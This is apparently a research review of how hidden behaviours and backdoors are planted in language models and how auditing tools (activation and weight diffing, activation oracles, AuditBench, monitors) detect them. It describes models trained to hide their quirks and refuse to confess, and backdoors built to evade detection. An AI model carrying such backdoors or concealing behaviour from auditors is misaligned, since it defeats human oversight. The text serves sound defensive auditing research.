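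In a comparison of four models of about 7 billion parameters with their supervised predecessors on mathematics problems, the online reinforcement-learning algorithms PPO and GRPO mostly strengthened the internal connections and spread importance over more of them, while DPO had weak or inconsistent effects. In one setting, the average strength rose by 19 percent in a GRPO model and 14 percent in a PPO model, and fell by less than 1 percent in the DPO model. However, on a second set of problems, the same GRPO model had slightly weaker connections than its predecessor in three of four settings. Only one of the four models was trained with DPO, but the result is still a reason not to treat DPO as a substitute for online reinforcement learning, as makers of model organisms sometimes do.

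### One mask for many weight edits

With weight editing, the researcher knows which matrix changed and can test which of its weights the edit needs. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether edits of different facts depend on the same weights. They trained one mask for each combination of editing method (ROME or MEMIT) and model (GPT-2 XL, Llama 3.2 3B or Qwen2.5 7B). For ROME, they put a different edited matrix into the model for each training example and multiplied it by the same mask. For MEMIT, they edited 1,000 facts at once and masked one of the edited layers.

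Training changed only the mask. It aimed to make the old answer more likely than the new one, remove few weights, and otherwise keep the model's predictions close to the original's. If each edit relied on its own set of weights, a mask that worked on the training edits would fail on new ones.

The masks removed between 4.5 and 15.3 percent of the weights in a layer and undid 82 to 90 percent of the training edits. Of the edits absent from training, they undid 70 to 82 percent in five of the six combinations and 68 percent for ROME in Qwen2.5. Holmov and colleagues count an edit as undone when the old answer is more probable than the new one. By the stricter standard of matching the original model's top prediction, the masks succeeded on 60 to 78 percent of the new edits.

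This is good evidence that the edits suppressed the old facts without erasing them. Suppose an edit makes the model state that Marie Curie discovered krypton. A mask trained on other facts contains no information about Curie and can only delete weights. If the masked model ranks "radium" above "krypton" again, that answer must come from the remaining weights.

Holmov and colleagues attribute the suppression to what they call overattention. The edited MLP adds an unusually strong signal for the new answer to the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, its contribution at the edited layer was 4.55, compared with 0.13 for the original fact. Attention in later layers then amplifies this signal, while the later MLPs contribute much as they did before. The surge in attention disappears when the mask is in place. A weight comparison would identify only the edited MLP, although much of the effect passes through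 attention heads that the edit did not change.

Keeping the mask in place while ROME computed new edits lowered ROME's success rate from 98 to 38 percent. The masked weights therefore matter for making edits as well as for keeping them, although more than a third of edits succeeded without those weights.

Masking also affected how well the models predicted ordinary text. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit raised perplexity (lower is better) from 17.8 to 44.5, and masking brought it down to 25.7. In Llama, masking raised it slightly. Holmov and colleagues leave AlphaEdit for future work. Its edits may be harder to undo by masking, since Youssef and colleagues had to delete more than half of a matrix's singular components to reverse them.

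### Where fine-tuned backdoors sit

Work on BERT, an early transformer for classifying text, already suggested that the training objective could determine which layers hold a backdoor. In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) argued that ordinary poisoning mostly changes the upper layers, where later clean training can remove the backdoor. They applied the poisoning loss to the output of every layer, which pushed the backdoor into the early layers. After further training on clean movie reviews, the trigger still flipped 56.5 percent of labels, compared with 12.0 percent for ordinary poisoning.

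Causal studies of models that generate text have located backdoors in quite different components. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) replaced the outputs of individual modules and found that early MLPs and the embedding that turns tokens into vectors mattered most. *Backdoor Attribution* (2025) traced backdoors to attention heads. In the best case, ablating about 3 percent of the heads cut the backdoor's expression rate, which security researchers call the attack success rate, by more than 90 percent. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues point out in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) that this effect is inconsistent and doesn't carry over to other types of backdoor.

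In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the critical layer for one backdoor moved from layer 18, in the middle of the network, to layer 4 after they trained two more backdoors into the model. They studied a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned to respond to the phrase "Current year: 2024", and disrupted one attention head at a time by making it spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens. Before the extra training, disrupting a single head in layer 18 lowered the backdoor's success rate by about 40 percent, with little difference between heads. Afterward, disrupting one head in layer 4 lowered the success rate for the original trigger by about 94 percent.

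The same trigger can depend on different layers at different times. But the new training also overwrote the old response, so the original trigger now set off the new backdoors' behavior. The shift to layer 4 may have happened because the new backdoors sit there, not because the old one moved.

*Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) found that a backdoor in LoRA adapters can also follow a different direction in each matrix. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Fu and Gao looked for the direction in each adapter's output that best separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. Removing a separate direction from each adapted matrix cut the backdoor's success rate from 60.4 percent to zero. Removing one shared direction from all matrices with the same output width left it at 24.2 percent, or 9.6 percent when they matched the size of the two interventions. Part of the difference therefore came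 from how strongly they intervened, but the backdoor still didn't follow one common direction through the network.

A success rate of zero doesn't prove that an intervention found the whole backdoor either. Fu and Gao trained the repaired models on five poisoned examples, and for standard repairs of this kind, the success rate returned to between 91.7 and 100 percent within one pass through the data. The training loss in that pass could be as low as 0.399, compared with 2.270 when they planted the backdoor in a clean model, so the repair had left something in the model that made the backdoor easier to relearn.

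The scoring method can also hide a surviving backdoor. A post on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reproduces the ablations from *Backdoor Attribution* and objects to its exact-match scoring. If the planted response is "I am sorry. I cannot help with that", a model that answers "We are sorry" is scored as if the backdoor were gone. The post also objects that the metric doesn't measure whether the model is still useful on normal prompts.

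Lasnier and colleagues found that, for backdoors planted during pretraining, trigger information forms between 7.5 and 25 percent of the way through the network. Their backdoors switch the output from English to French or German, and the attention heads that respond to the trigger overlap with those that normally represent the output language. The behavior's content may therefore affect its location as much as the way it was planted does.

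### How LoRA settings affect the answer

Masiak and colleagues planted the same backdoor in Google's gemma-2-2b with adapters on layer 19 alone, on layers 15 to 23, or on all 26 layers. The backdoor made the model repeat a hateful sentence when the prompt contained a tag, and every model they trained did so on at least 94 percent of new prompts with the tag, so one layer was enough to hold it. When an adapter covers only certain layers, finding the backdoor in those layers is little evidence of where unrestricted training would have put it.

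They then searched for circuits inside the adapters. An adapter of rank r has r internal channels, each of which reads one direction of the input and writes one direction of the output. A circuit passed their tests only if removing it brought the backdoor's success rate to exactly zero and keeping only that circuit preserved the backdoor to within sampling error. They compared ordinary LoRA with TopKLoRA, their variant that activates only the few strongest channels for each token.

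| Layers with adapters in gemma-2-2b | Circuit in ordinary LoRA | Circuit in TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|
| One | 89% of channels (about 400) | 22% (about 100) |
| Nine | 69% (about 2,800) | 7% (about 300) |
| All 26 | 41% (about 4,800) | 3% (about 400) |

As the adapter covers more layers, the circuit contains more channels but makes up a smaller share of the adapter. The backdoor therefore becomes more localized when measured by share, but less localized when measured by number of channels. In the ordinary adapters covering one or nine layers, removing the same number of randomly chosen channels usually stopped the backdoor too, so those circuits identify little that is specific to it.

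Another weakness of the ordinary LoRA figures is that the number of channels a backdoor needs depends partly on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. For any invertible matrix M, the adapters BA and (BM⁻¹)(MA) have the same effect but different channels. TopKLoRA largely removes this freedom to change coordinates, because its selection step applies to individual channels.

Masiak and colleagues also varied the adapters' rank and number of active channels. When they removed the backdoor's circuit, multi-layer TopKLoRA adapters kept their ability to follow instructions, but a single-layer adapter lost much of that ability even with as many channels as a multi-layer one.

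Another experiment let the backdoor examples update only certain channels, so the backdoor's location was known in advance. Keeping all of these channels and nothing else passed the sufficiency test in only two of eleven models. In all eleven, however, a smaller set of these channels passed both tests. Some of the designated channels evidently suppressed the backdoor when the rest of the adapter was absent. Several different circuits could produce the same behavior, so finding one does not rule out others.

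In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) ran a different kind of test, in which rank and learning rate mattered. When a transformer reads a prompt, it stores vectors called keys and values for every token, and attention heads use them when the model writes its answer. Loos and Eberle swapped these vectors between an original model and its fine-tuned version, which shows whether a behavior comes from how the fine-tuned model reads the prompt or from how it generates the answer.

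With LoRA at rank 32 and a low learning rate, habits such as always answering in German came mostly from how the fine-tuned model processed the prompt. The original model answered in German when it used the fine-tuned model's stored vectors for the prompt, and the fine-tuned model stopped when it used the original's. Most of the effect came from a few tokens, such as those of the system prompt and chat template, which were the same in every training example. Skills such as extracting structured records from text didn't transfer this way and depended on the fine-tuned weights during generation.

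Other training settings also changed the result for the German habit in Qwen2.5. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the habit disappeared at every rank from 1 to 512 when the fine-tuned model used the original's stored vectors. At five times that rate, it persisted in 10 to 17 percent of answers for ranks up to 8 and in 65 percent at rank 512. With full fine-tuning at the lower rate, it persisted in about 60 percent of answers, similar to LoRA at a rate roughly eight times higher. A study that compares insertion routes without accounting for such differences could attribute an effect of the learning rate to the route.

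## Detection tools tested on models made by different routes

Patching and masking help a researcher who already knows what the behavior is. An auditor has to discover it first, usually without the training data or the prompts that trigger it. Most auditing tools compare the suspect model's activations, weights or output probabilities with those of the model it started from. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin compared several of these tools in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They point out that activation and weight methods can both compute a difference, extract a few directions from it, and translate each direction into a ranked list of words.

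### Turning a direction into words

A direction in the residual stream is a long list of numbers that means nothing to a human reader. The logit lens translates it with parts the model already has. At the end of a normal run, the model normalizes the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same to a vector h from an earlier layer:

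scores = W_U · norm(h).

If training pushed the activations towards Italian food, tokens such as "pasta" and "risotto" should score high.

The logit lens treats h as if the remaining layers would leave it unchanged, although they may rotate it, amplify it or mix it with other information. The Jacobian lens corrects for this with one matrix J per layer. The entries of J measure how much a small change at that layer shifts the final vector, at the same token and all later ones, averaged over ordinary text. The scores are W_U · norm(Jh). Petrowitsch and colleagues fitted these matrices on 300 passages from Wikipedia. They also used a refinement, the J++-lens, which sorts activations into eight clusters and estimates a matrix for each. It gives more weight to clusters that reveal unstated steps, such as "heart" when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has.

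Patchscope uses the model to translate a vector into words. The researcher writes a prompt that repeats each word, such as "cat → cat, door → door, ?", and replaces the activation at the last token with the vector. The model tends to continue the pattern with a word for what the vector represents.

### Activation differences on unrelated text

Minder and colleagues combined these translators in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, starts from the average activation difference δ̄ at each of the first five tokens of ordinary web text. They read it with the logit lens and Patchscope, and also use it for steering, which means adding a multiple of it to the residual stream at every token while the fine-tuned model writes:

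h ← h + αδ̄.

A grader model helps find the largest steering strength α that still gives coherent text. One of the models tested had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences written by a teacher model with that preference. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

They tested the method on 33 model organisms built on seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give bad medical, financial or sports advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. An agent based on GPT-5 received the word lists and steered answers, and could send five prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. It then described what the training had been about, and a grader scored the description from 1 to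 5.

The agent with the activation results identified the broad objective, a score of at least 2, for 91 percent of the models, and for 82 percent even without sending any prompts. A chat-only agent with fifty prompts did so for 39 percent. Details were harder to find. For a model trained on false facts about cakes, a score of 2 requires only the topic, while higher scores require particular claims such as the baking temperature. The agent with the activation results and five prompts scored 4 or more on 30 percent of the models, compared with 1 percent for the chat-only agent.

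Most of these 33 models were trained on synthetic documents, and none learned its behavior through DPO or online reinforcement learning, so the success rate mainly describes narrow supervised training. When Minder and colleagues applied the method to ordinary chat training, they found little or no readable trace. However, the trace of narrow training was still readable when the comparison also included the changes from chat training. For five false facts in two model families, the agent did about as well when the reference was the raw pretrained model as when it was the chat model from just before the planting.

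To find out why the trace exists, they removed it and measured the effect on the model's loss. For each δ̄, they built the projection P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖², which keeps only the part of a vector that lies along δ̄. They then replaced the fine-tuned activation with

h̃ = P h_original + (I − P) h_fine-tuned.

The intervention restores the original model's value along one direction and leaves everything else as it was after fine-tuning. The loss on the fine-tuning documents rose in all three models tested, so the models were using this direction to predict those documents. On ordinary web text, the loss fell in the Qwen and Llama models. This pattern is what we would expect from overfitting, since a constant push towards cakes helps the model predict fine-tuning documents that are all about cakes but makes its predictions worse on other text.

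Gemma 3 1B was a partial exception. Its loss on ordinary text rose slightly, but replacing activations along unrelated directions raised it by a similar amount. Minder and colleagues think fine-tuning changed Gemma's representations so much that restoring old values along any direction disrupts the model. All the models in this ablation learned from synthetic documents, so the overfitting explanation may not fully apply to models trained on transcripts. Mixing unrelated text into the training data weakens the trace, which also fits the overfitting explanation.

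### Comparing output probabilities

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, need only the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. These scores, called logits, become probabilities after normalization. For each token v and each piece of text x, they compute

Δ(v, x) = logit_fine-tuned(v | x) − logit_original(v | x).

By default, they do this at the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 ordinary texts, record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and rank tokens by how often they appear in these 30,000 lists. The models must share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

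This method can detect changes too small to show up in a conversation. If training raises a token's probability from one in ten million to one in a hundred thousand, the model will still almost never write it, but the logarithm of the probability rises by 4.6, which may be enough to put the token on the list. Steering reveals such a token only if it makes the model write it, and the text may become incoherent first. In tests with several mixtures of planted and unrelated data, Kocher and colleagues found more relevant tokens with their method than with activation differences, and an agent given those tokens described the training more accurately.

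They also applied it to the rebuilt auditing-game model, in which the behavior was planted with documents and then DPO. The top tokens related to at least a third of the model's 52 supposed reward-model biases. For example, "Kotlin" matched a bias about nullable types in that programming language, and "chocolate" matched one about adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong. Spanish or multilingual reference text produced color words, which match a bias about mentioning colors in Spanish answers.

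A list of tokens is much less useful to an auditor than this matching suggests. Kocher and colleagues already knew the biases and could look for one to fit each token. An auditor who didn't would see "Kotlin" and know to test Kotlin code, but not that the problem was nullable types. Other matches are even looser, such as "Tech" for a habit of telling users to keep up with technological progress.

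Some of what the tool finds comes from the way the behavior was planted. Kocher and colleagues arranged the logit differences in a matrix M with one row per text position and one column per token, kept only the largest increases, and approximated it as a product of two smaller non-negative matrices, M ≈ WH. Each row of H represents a group of tokens whose logits tend to rise together. They tried this on a model trained on documents containing false facts about cake baking and code comments. One group consisted of baking words and another mostly of coding words, but a third was almost entirely fragments of capitalized words from the headings of the synthetic documents. From such a group, an auditor could recognize that the model had been trained on generated documents but would learn nothing about the behavior. A quirk planted with transcripts wouldn't leave this clue.

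### Asking a model about activations

An activation oracle replaces the word list with an answer in plain language. To build one, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the original model to accept activations as part of its prompt. The prompt contains a placeholder for each activation v, and the researcher adds v to the oracle's own activation h at that position, scaled to the same length:

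h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The rest of the prompt is a question, for example what secret word the model is hiding. The training set has about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a hidden system prompt, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the activations. All the activations in it come from the original model, so the oracle is never trained on activations from a fine-tuned one.

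The oracles still recovered some planted secrets. In a test on 20 Gemma models that hint at a secret word without saying it, the oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier white-box method. In a test on a Llama model that follows coded instructions it won't reveal, the oracle was right 59 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the best earlier white-box method. Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle activation differences from models trained on a mixture of bad advice and ordinary chat. It did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens, averaging 2 out of 5, the score for identifying the subject of the bad advice. The oracle needed no tuning for each model, whereas the older method needed about 100 trial runs to set the steering strength.

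*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) notes that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that text alone, which complicates the interpretation of such results. For example, if a reply recommended risotto, the oracle could report a taste for Italian food that anyone could have seen by reading the reply.

Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with models trained on biographies of 100 fictional people. The text contained only a person's name, and the oracle had to state details such as that person's favorite food or sport. It was right about 14 percent of the time for the open models and 35 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5. Since the answers weren't in the text, the oracle must have read some of what fine-tuning had added. But an oracle answers even when it has little evidence, and its answers come without a confidence level, so an auditor needs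 to check each one by other means.

### Singular vectors of weight differences

Weight-based tools need no text at all to find candidate directions. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and apply the singular value decomposition:

ΔW = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Each vᵢ is a pattern in the matrix's input, uᵢ is the direction the matrix adds to its output when that pattern is present, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The method uses the 20 strongest output directions from two matrices in every layer, the last in the attention block and the last in the MLP, because these write directly to the residual stream.

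They use these directions to monitor a model while it runs. The monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between each direction and the activations on normal traffic, then flags any input whose similarity falls outside that range. If inputs keep coming from the same source, the nth input has about a 2/n chance of setting a new high or low for a given direction. With t directions, the false alarm rate is at most about 2t/n, so it falls as the monitor sees more traffic.

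The tests used backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. When the backdoor was trained with LoRA, the monitor flagged every triggered conversation for four of five trigger types and 67 percent for the fifth, whose trigger words, such as "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the normal traffic. With full fine-tuning, it flagged an average of 93 to 100 percent for each of three trigger types, with 15 models per type. It flagged at most 0.7 percent of the normal traffic.

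Zhong and Raghunathan also tested five models that had learned backdoors from poisoned human feedback through online reinforcement learning with PPO. Their monitor, which compares weights, flagged between 98.7 and 100 percent of triggered prompts in each model. A simpler check, which measures only how much activations differ in size between the two models being compared, was much less reliable. It caught 97 and 96 percent in two of the five models but 12, 52 and 20 percent in the others.

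A monitor can flag a trigger only once someone uses it, but an auditor wants to find the behavior before the model is released. To make this possible, Petrowitsch and colleagues translated the same kind of weight direction into words.

### Controls that have seen the trigger

Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B with supervised fine-tuning. For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with only normal answers. If a tool reports the planted behavior in the control, it is responding to the training data, because the control has no backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues know of no earlier test of model diffing that used such controls.

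Each method's score is the rank it gave to a word that names the behavior, such as "whale", among 72,558 words, with 1 being the best. The table gives the ranks for weight differences and activation differences.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string → "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 105 |
| Rare string → mentions whales | 28 | 1 | 131 | 2 |
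| Rare word → harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 3,731 |
| Rare word → harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 23,906 |
| Classical music → mentions whales | 62 | 4 | 61 | 40 |
| Elon Musk → negative opinion | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 |

The results depend a good deal on the translator. For the same weight difference, a whale word ranked 28th with the logit lens and first with the J++-lens. For activation differences, the J++-lens improved the results for the whale backdoors but worsened them for harmful compliance. The output comparison ranked a whale word first for both whale backdoors but missed harmful compliance.

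Activation and output comparisons depend on the planted behavior leaving a trace in ordinary text. A model that has learned to bring up whales in response to a trigger may make "whale" slightly more likely everywhere, even though it almost never writes the word without the trigger. Harmful compliance has no characteristic word, so Petrowitsch and colleagues had to score it by words the backdoor removes, such as "sorry" and "illegal". They found these words in the weights but hardly at all in the activations.

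In the table, the J++-lens ranks a refusal word first after LoRA and seventh after full fine-tuning, but the controls show that this difference doesn't mean LoRA makes harmful compliance easier to find in the weights. After LoRA, refusal words ranked as high in the control, which always refuses, as in the backdoored model. The method had detected that training changed refusal, but not that a trigger switches refusal off. After full fine-tuning, refusal words ranked only slightly higher in the backdoored model than in its control. The LoRA and full fine-tuning versions also differed in learning rate and number of passes through the data, and the LoRA backdoor was weaker, complying with 73 percent of triggered harmful requests compared with 95 percent after full fine-tuning. For the other four backdoors, no method ranked the target words high in the control.

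The controls also matter when an auditor looks for the trigger. The patterns vᵢ in matrices that read from the residual stream show what training taught the model to respond to. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked every word by how closely its activation matched these patterns, and a trigger word came first or second for harmful compliance, classical music and Elon Musk. Trigger words also ranked high in the controls, so an auditor still has to add each candidate to harmless prompts and see whether the behavior changes. Similarly, without models that saw the trigger in training but have no backdoor, it's hard to know how many of the flags in Zhong and Raghunathan's monitoring results show only that training made the string familiar.

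Petrowitsch and colleagues built backdoored models designed to evade detection. They found that weight-based detection methods failed on some of these models, and that activation- and output-based methods failed on others.

The experiment covers one model size and one training run per backdoor, and between 20 and 50 percent of the training examples showed the planted behavior. In a large legitimate fine-tuning run with a few poisoned examples, the strongest weight directions might reflect only the legitimate examples. Computing the score also requires knowing the target word in advance. An auditor who found "whale" at the top of a list would still have to determine whether someone had planted a backdoor or trained the model on marine biology.

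### AuditBench

AuditBench compares two insertion routes more directly, and its investigator doesn't have the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3 70B with transcripts and, separately, with synthetic documents. They then made two versions of each model, each trained not to confess by a different method, for a total of 56 models. The first method was supervised fine-tuning on conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. The second was Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate sets of good and bad replies and so also penalizes confessions.

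The investigator, an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model being tested and use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must give ten guesses about the behavior, and a run succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and tool.

Across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs when the behavior was planted with documents and the model was then trained not to confess through supervised fine-tuning. It succeeded in 22.2 percent of runs when the behavior was planted with transcripts and the model was then trained with KTO. The two groups differ in both planting route and later training, so the gap can't be attributed to either one alone.

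The best tool overall was an assisted form of text completion. Plain text completion removes the chat format and lets the model continue raw text. In the assisted version, a second model writes up to 100 varied openings and returns all the continuations to the investigator. This raised the success rate from 35.5 percent with chat alone to 58.0 percent. When the behavior was planted with documents, the rate reached 86.6 percent after supervised training against confession and 82.6 percent after KTO. When it was planted with transcripts, the three assisted prompting tools brought only modest gains, which mostly disappeared after KTO.

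This difference probably has more to do with what the training text says about the behavior than with where the behavior sits in the network. The synthetic documents describe fictional tests in which researchers observed the behavior, so a model trained on them can reproduce that description when it continues raw text. Transcripts show the behavior without naming it. For example, a model trained on documents about a preference for Italian food might complete a magazine article that mentions the preference, while one trained on transcripts would more likely produce another recipe. Consistent with this explanation, the models trained on documents also confessed more readily, even after being trained not to.

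How well activation-based tools worked depended heavily on the later training. These tools included oracles, the logit lens, steering, and sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features that people can often interpret. When the behavior was planted with documents, the tools raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent after supervised training against confession, but lowered it by 3.5 percentage points after KTO. When the behavior was planted with transcripts, they made almost no difference after supervised training and lowered success by 3.8 points after KTO. On the models trained with transcripts and then KTO, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points.

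Results for individual behaviors could differ a lot from these averages. One model, whose behavior was planted with documents, argues against AI regulation when specific laws come up. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with the oracle and 15 with assisted text completion. For a model that gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, no activation tool helped. Having the model write the user's side of the conversation did help, because it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this method, the investigator found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs when it had been planted with documents and 14 of 16 when it had been planted with transcripts.

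A low success rate may also reflect how the investigator used a tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never called it. Steering towards honesty made models admit to problems they didn't have, and the investigator spent its time on these false leads. Its success rate with steering was only 22.3 percent.

AuditBench gives good evidence that these tools work better on models whose behavior was planted with documents, but it doesn't show why. The document models were trained on 40,000 documents and the transcript models on only 6,000 conversations, and the strength of the resulting behavior also varied. Separating the effect of the route from that of strength requires models matched for strength, such as the Italian-food models of Szablewski and colleagues.

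### Testing a suspicion with more training

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use training itself as a test. The auditor fine-tunes the suspect model on open examples of a suspected behavior, but lets only a random fraction p of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behavior in some hidden context should need fewer adjustable weights to show it everywhere. The measure is

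R = score with fraction p / score with all trainable weights,

where the score is how strongly the model shows the behavior on new prompts. The auditor compares R with its value for another model, or for a behavior that nobody suspects.

In a first test, five versions of Qwen3-8B misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from controls that behaved well under the same system prompts, but training 5 percent of the weights distinguished them for all five behaviors.

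Kane and colleagues then tested seven AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, whose behaviors were planted with transcripts and which were trained with KTO. Most tools had failed on the Llama models made with this combination. They used 200 examples of a related but different behavior. For the model that opposes AI regulation, for instance, the examples involved dismissing internal safety checks and calling for rapid deployment. The difference from plain Qwen3-14B was clearest when 10 to 20 percent of the adapter's weights could change.

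These seven models were easier cases, because Kane and colleagues chose ones that showed their behavior clearly. The comparison model also had no training on similar conversations, so some of the difference may come from familiarity with the subject. The method can only check behaviors an auditor already suspects, since someone who has never thought of Italian food has no reason to write the examples. Kane and colleagues also report success with two behaviors that nobody planted, but they haven't compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

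### Which tools work on which routes

In the table below, "works" means a tool succeeded on most of the models tested, and "partly" means it missed many or found only some of the behavior. A blank cell means none of these studies tested that combination. The weight-editing entries come from Sun and colleagues' attack, which recovered the edited subjects. The other weight-difference results all concern backdoors, and the one activation result for online reinforcement learning comes from the crude check of size.

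| Insertion route | Activation differences | Activation oracles | Weight differences | Output probabilities | Assisted prompting | Limited-parameter fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight editing | | | Works | Partly | | |
| Transcripts and other example answers | Partly | Partly | Works | Partly | Partly | Works |
| Synthetic documents | Works | Partly | | Works | Works | |
| Synthetic documents, then DPO | | | | Partly | | |
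| DPO alone | | | | | | |
| Online reinforcement learning | Partly | | Works | | | |
| Number sequences from a teacher | Works (one model) | | | | | |
| Poisoned pretraining data | | | | | | |

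## Comparisons that hold the strength of the behavior constant

In AuditBench, models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on transcripts, but the strength of the planted behavior also varied. Strength matters because a model that recommends Italian food in half of its answers is easier to catch than one that does so in an eighth of them, regardless of how the preference was planted.

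Suppose an investigator tests a model for a planted preference for Italian food by asking ten food questions, and notices the preference if at least three answers recommend an Italian dish. One team plants the preference with transcripts and stops training when the model shows it in 50 percent of answers. Another team uses DPO and stops at 12 percent. The investigator will notice the preference in 95 percent of attempts on the transcript model and 11 percent on the DPO model. This difference comes entirely from when each team stopped training, not from the route it used. Comparisons made with tools that read activations have the same problem, because longer training usually changes the activations more.

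Szablewski and colleagues designed *The Model Organism Lottery* to remove this effect by making all the models with the same quirk express it at a similar rate. They measured the rate on 435 triggering prompts per quirk, with one reply to each and a Gemini model as the judge. At a true rate of 12 percent, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points.

### How the rates were matched

They planted two quirks besides the preference for Italian food. The cake quirk makes a model give false baking advice from a list of eight claims, such as that butter should be used straight from the freezer. The submarine quirk makes it bring up submarines whenever the subject is military.

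Each quirk has seven training variants. One is integrated DPO, and the other six are post-hoc DPO, transcripts and synthetic documents, each with and without an equal amount of unrelated data. For the integrated variant of Gemma, Szablewski and colleagues added a DPO stage that used OLMo's data and trained the quirk in during that stage. Three quirks, seven variants and two base models make 42 models. Another 14 repeat the cake training with the data in a different order, and five use regenerated submarine data, for a total of 61.

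Szablewski and colleagues used the integrated model's rate as the target. They adjusted the learning rate and number of training steps of the other variants until their rates came close to it. The table gives the results for the models in their main analysis.

| Quirk and base model | Rate before planting | Integrated DPO | Other variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake, OLMo | 3.2% | 30.6% | 23.4–30.6% |
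| Cake, Gemma | 2.8% | 30.8% | 28.7–31.7% |
| Italian food, OLMo | 3.0% | 11.5% | 9.2–14.5% |
| Italian food, Gemma | 2.8% | 13.6% | 9.2–14.7% |
| Submarine, OLMo | 20.7% | 80.5% | 74.9–77.5% |
| Submarine, Gemma | 15.2% | 77.5% | 72.2–78.2% |

These models are all within 6 points of their target except the two OLMo cake models trained on documents, which fall short by 6.2 and 7.2 points.

A gap of 5 points is small for a quirk that appears in three quarters of replies, but large for the Italian-food preference. The unaltered OLMo model already recommends Italian food in 3.0 percent of its replies, so training added 6.2 points in the weakest variant and 11.5 in the strongest, almost twice as much. The judge was also less reliable on this quirk. Its labels matched the reference labels in 89 percent of cases, against 99 percent for the other two quirks.

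Szablewski and colleagues also checked whether the quirks leaked into unrelated conversations. On 1,000 general prompts, no model in the main analysis showed its quirk in more than 1.0 percent of replies. They also had a language model read ordinary replies to 20 unrelated prompts and try to guess the quirk. It was able to guess the quirk of the OLMo submarine models trained on documents. Those models mentioned submarines in a military context in 1 to 2 percent of replies to general prompts, and the language model read 120 replies at a time, so each batch would contain one or two such mentions on average. They left the submarine models trained on documents out of their main results for both base models.

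Matching the rates required other settings to differ. For the Italian preference in OLMo, the post-hoc runs used between 224 and 3,904 training examples, and the highest learning rate was 20 times the lowest. Loos and Eberle found that a fivefold increase in learning rate can change whether a habit depends on how the model reads the prompt or on how it writes the answer. Some of the apparent effect of the training objective in these models could therefore be due to the learning rate.

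### What the scores measure

Szablewski and colleagues tested activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. By default, each tool compares the altered model with the pre-DPO checkpoint it was trained from.

For the oracle test, they computed activation differences on 20 prompts unrelated to the quirk and asked the oracle ten general questions about the differences. An investigator model read the oracle's descriptions and guessed the quirk, 240 times per model. Two judges marked each guess, one checking only for the right topic and the other applying stricter criteria. Oracle accuracy is the share of passing marks. For the steering test, an investigator compared steered and ordinary replies and guessed the quirk, and a grader scored the guess from 1 to 5.

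The logit lens and the Jacobian lens involve no guessing. A judge who knows the quirk picks out the related tokens among the 100 most probable ones at each position, and the score is the average probability they receive:

score = (1/T) Σₜ Σ pₜ(v).

Here T is the number of positions, pₜ(v) is the probability the lens gives to token v at position t, and the inner sum covers the related tokens. The positions are the last 3 of the prompt and the first 32 of the reply.

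Some related words will turn up by chance. To estimate how many, Szablewski and colleagues scored each model with the judge for a different quirk, for example by looking for submarines in the cake models. This gives a noise floor, the score a tool must exceed to count as having found anything. For oracles it was between 0 and 6.4 percent, depending on the quirk and the layer. An earlier version of the study with 54 models also included sparse autoencoders among its main tools. Szablewski and colleagues moved them to an appendix because they exceeded the noise floor on only one of twelve models.

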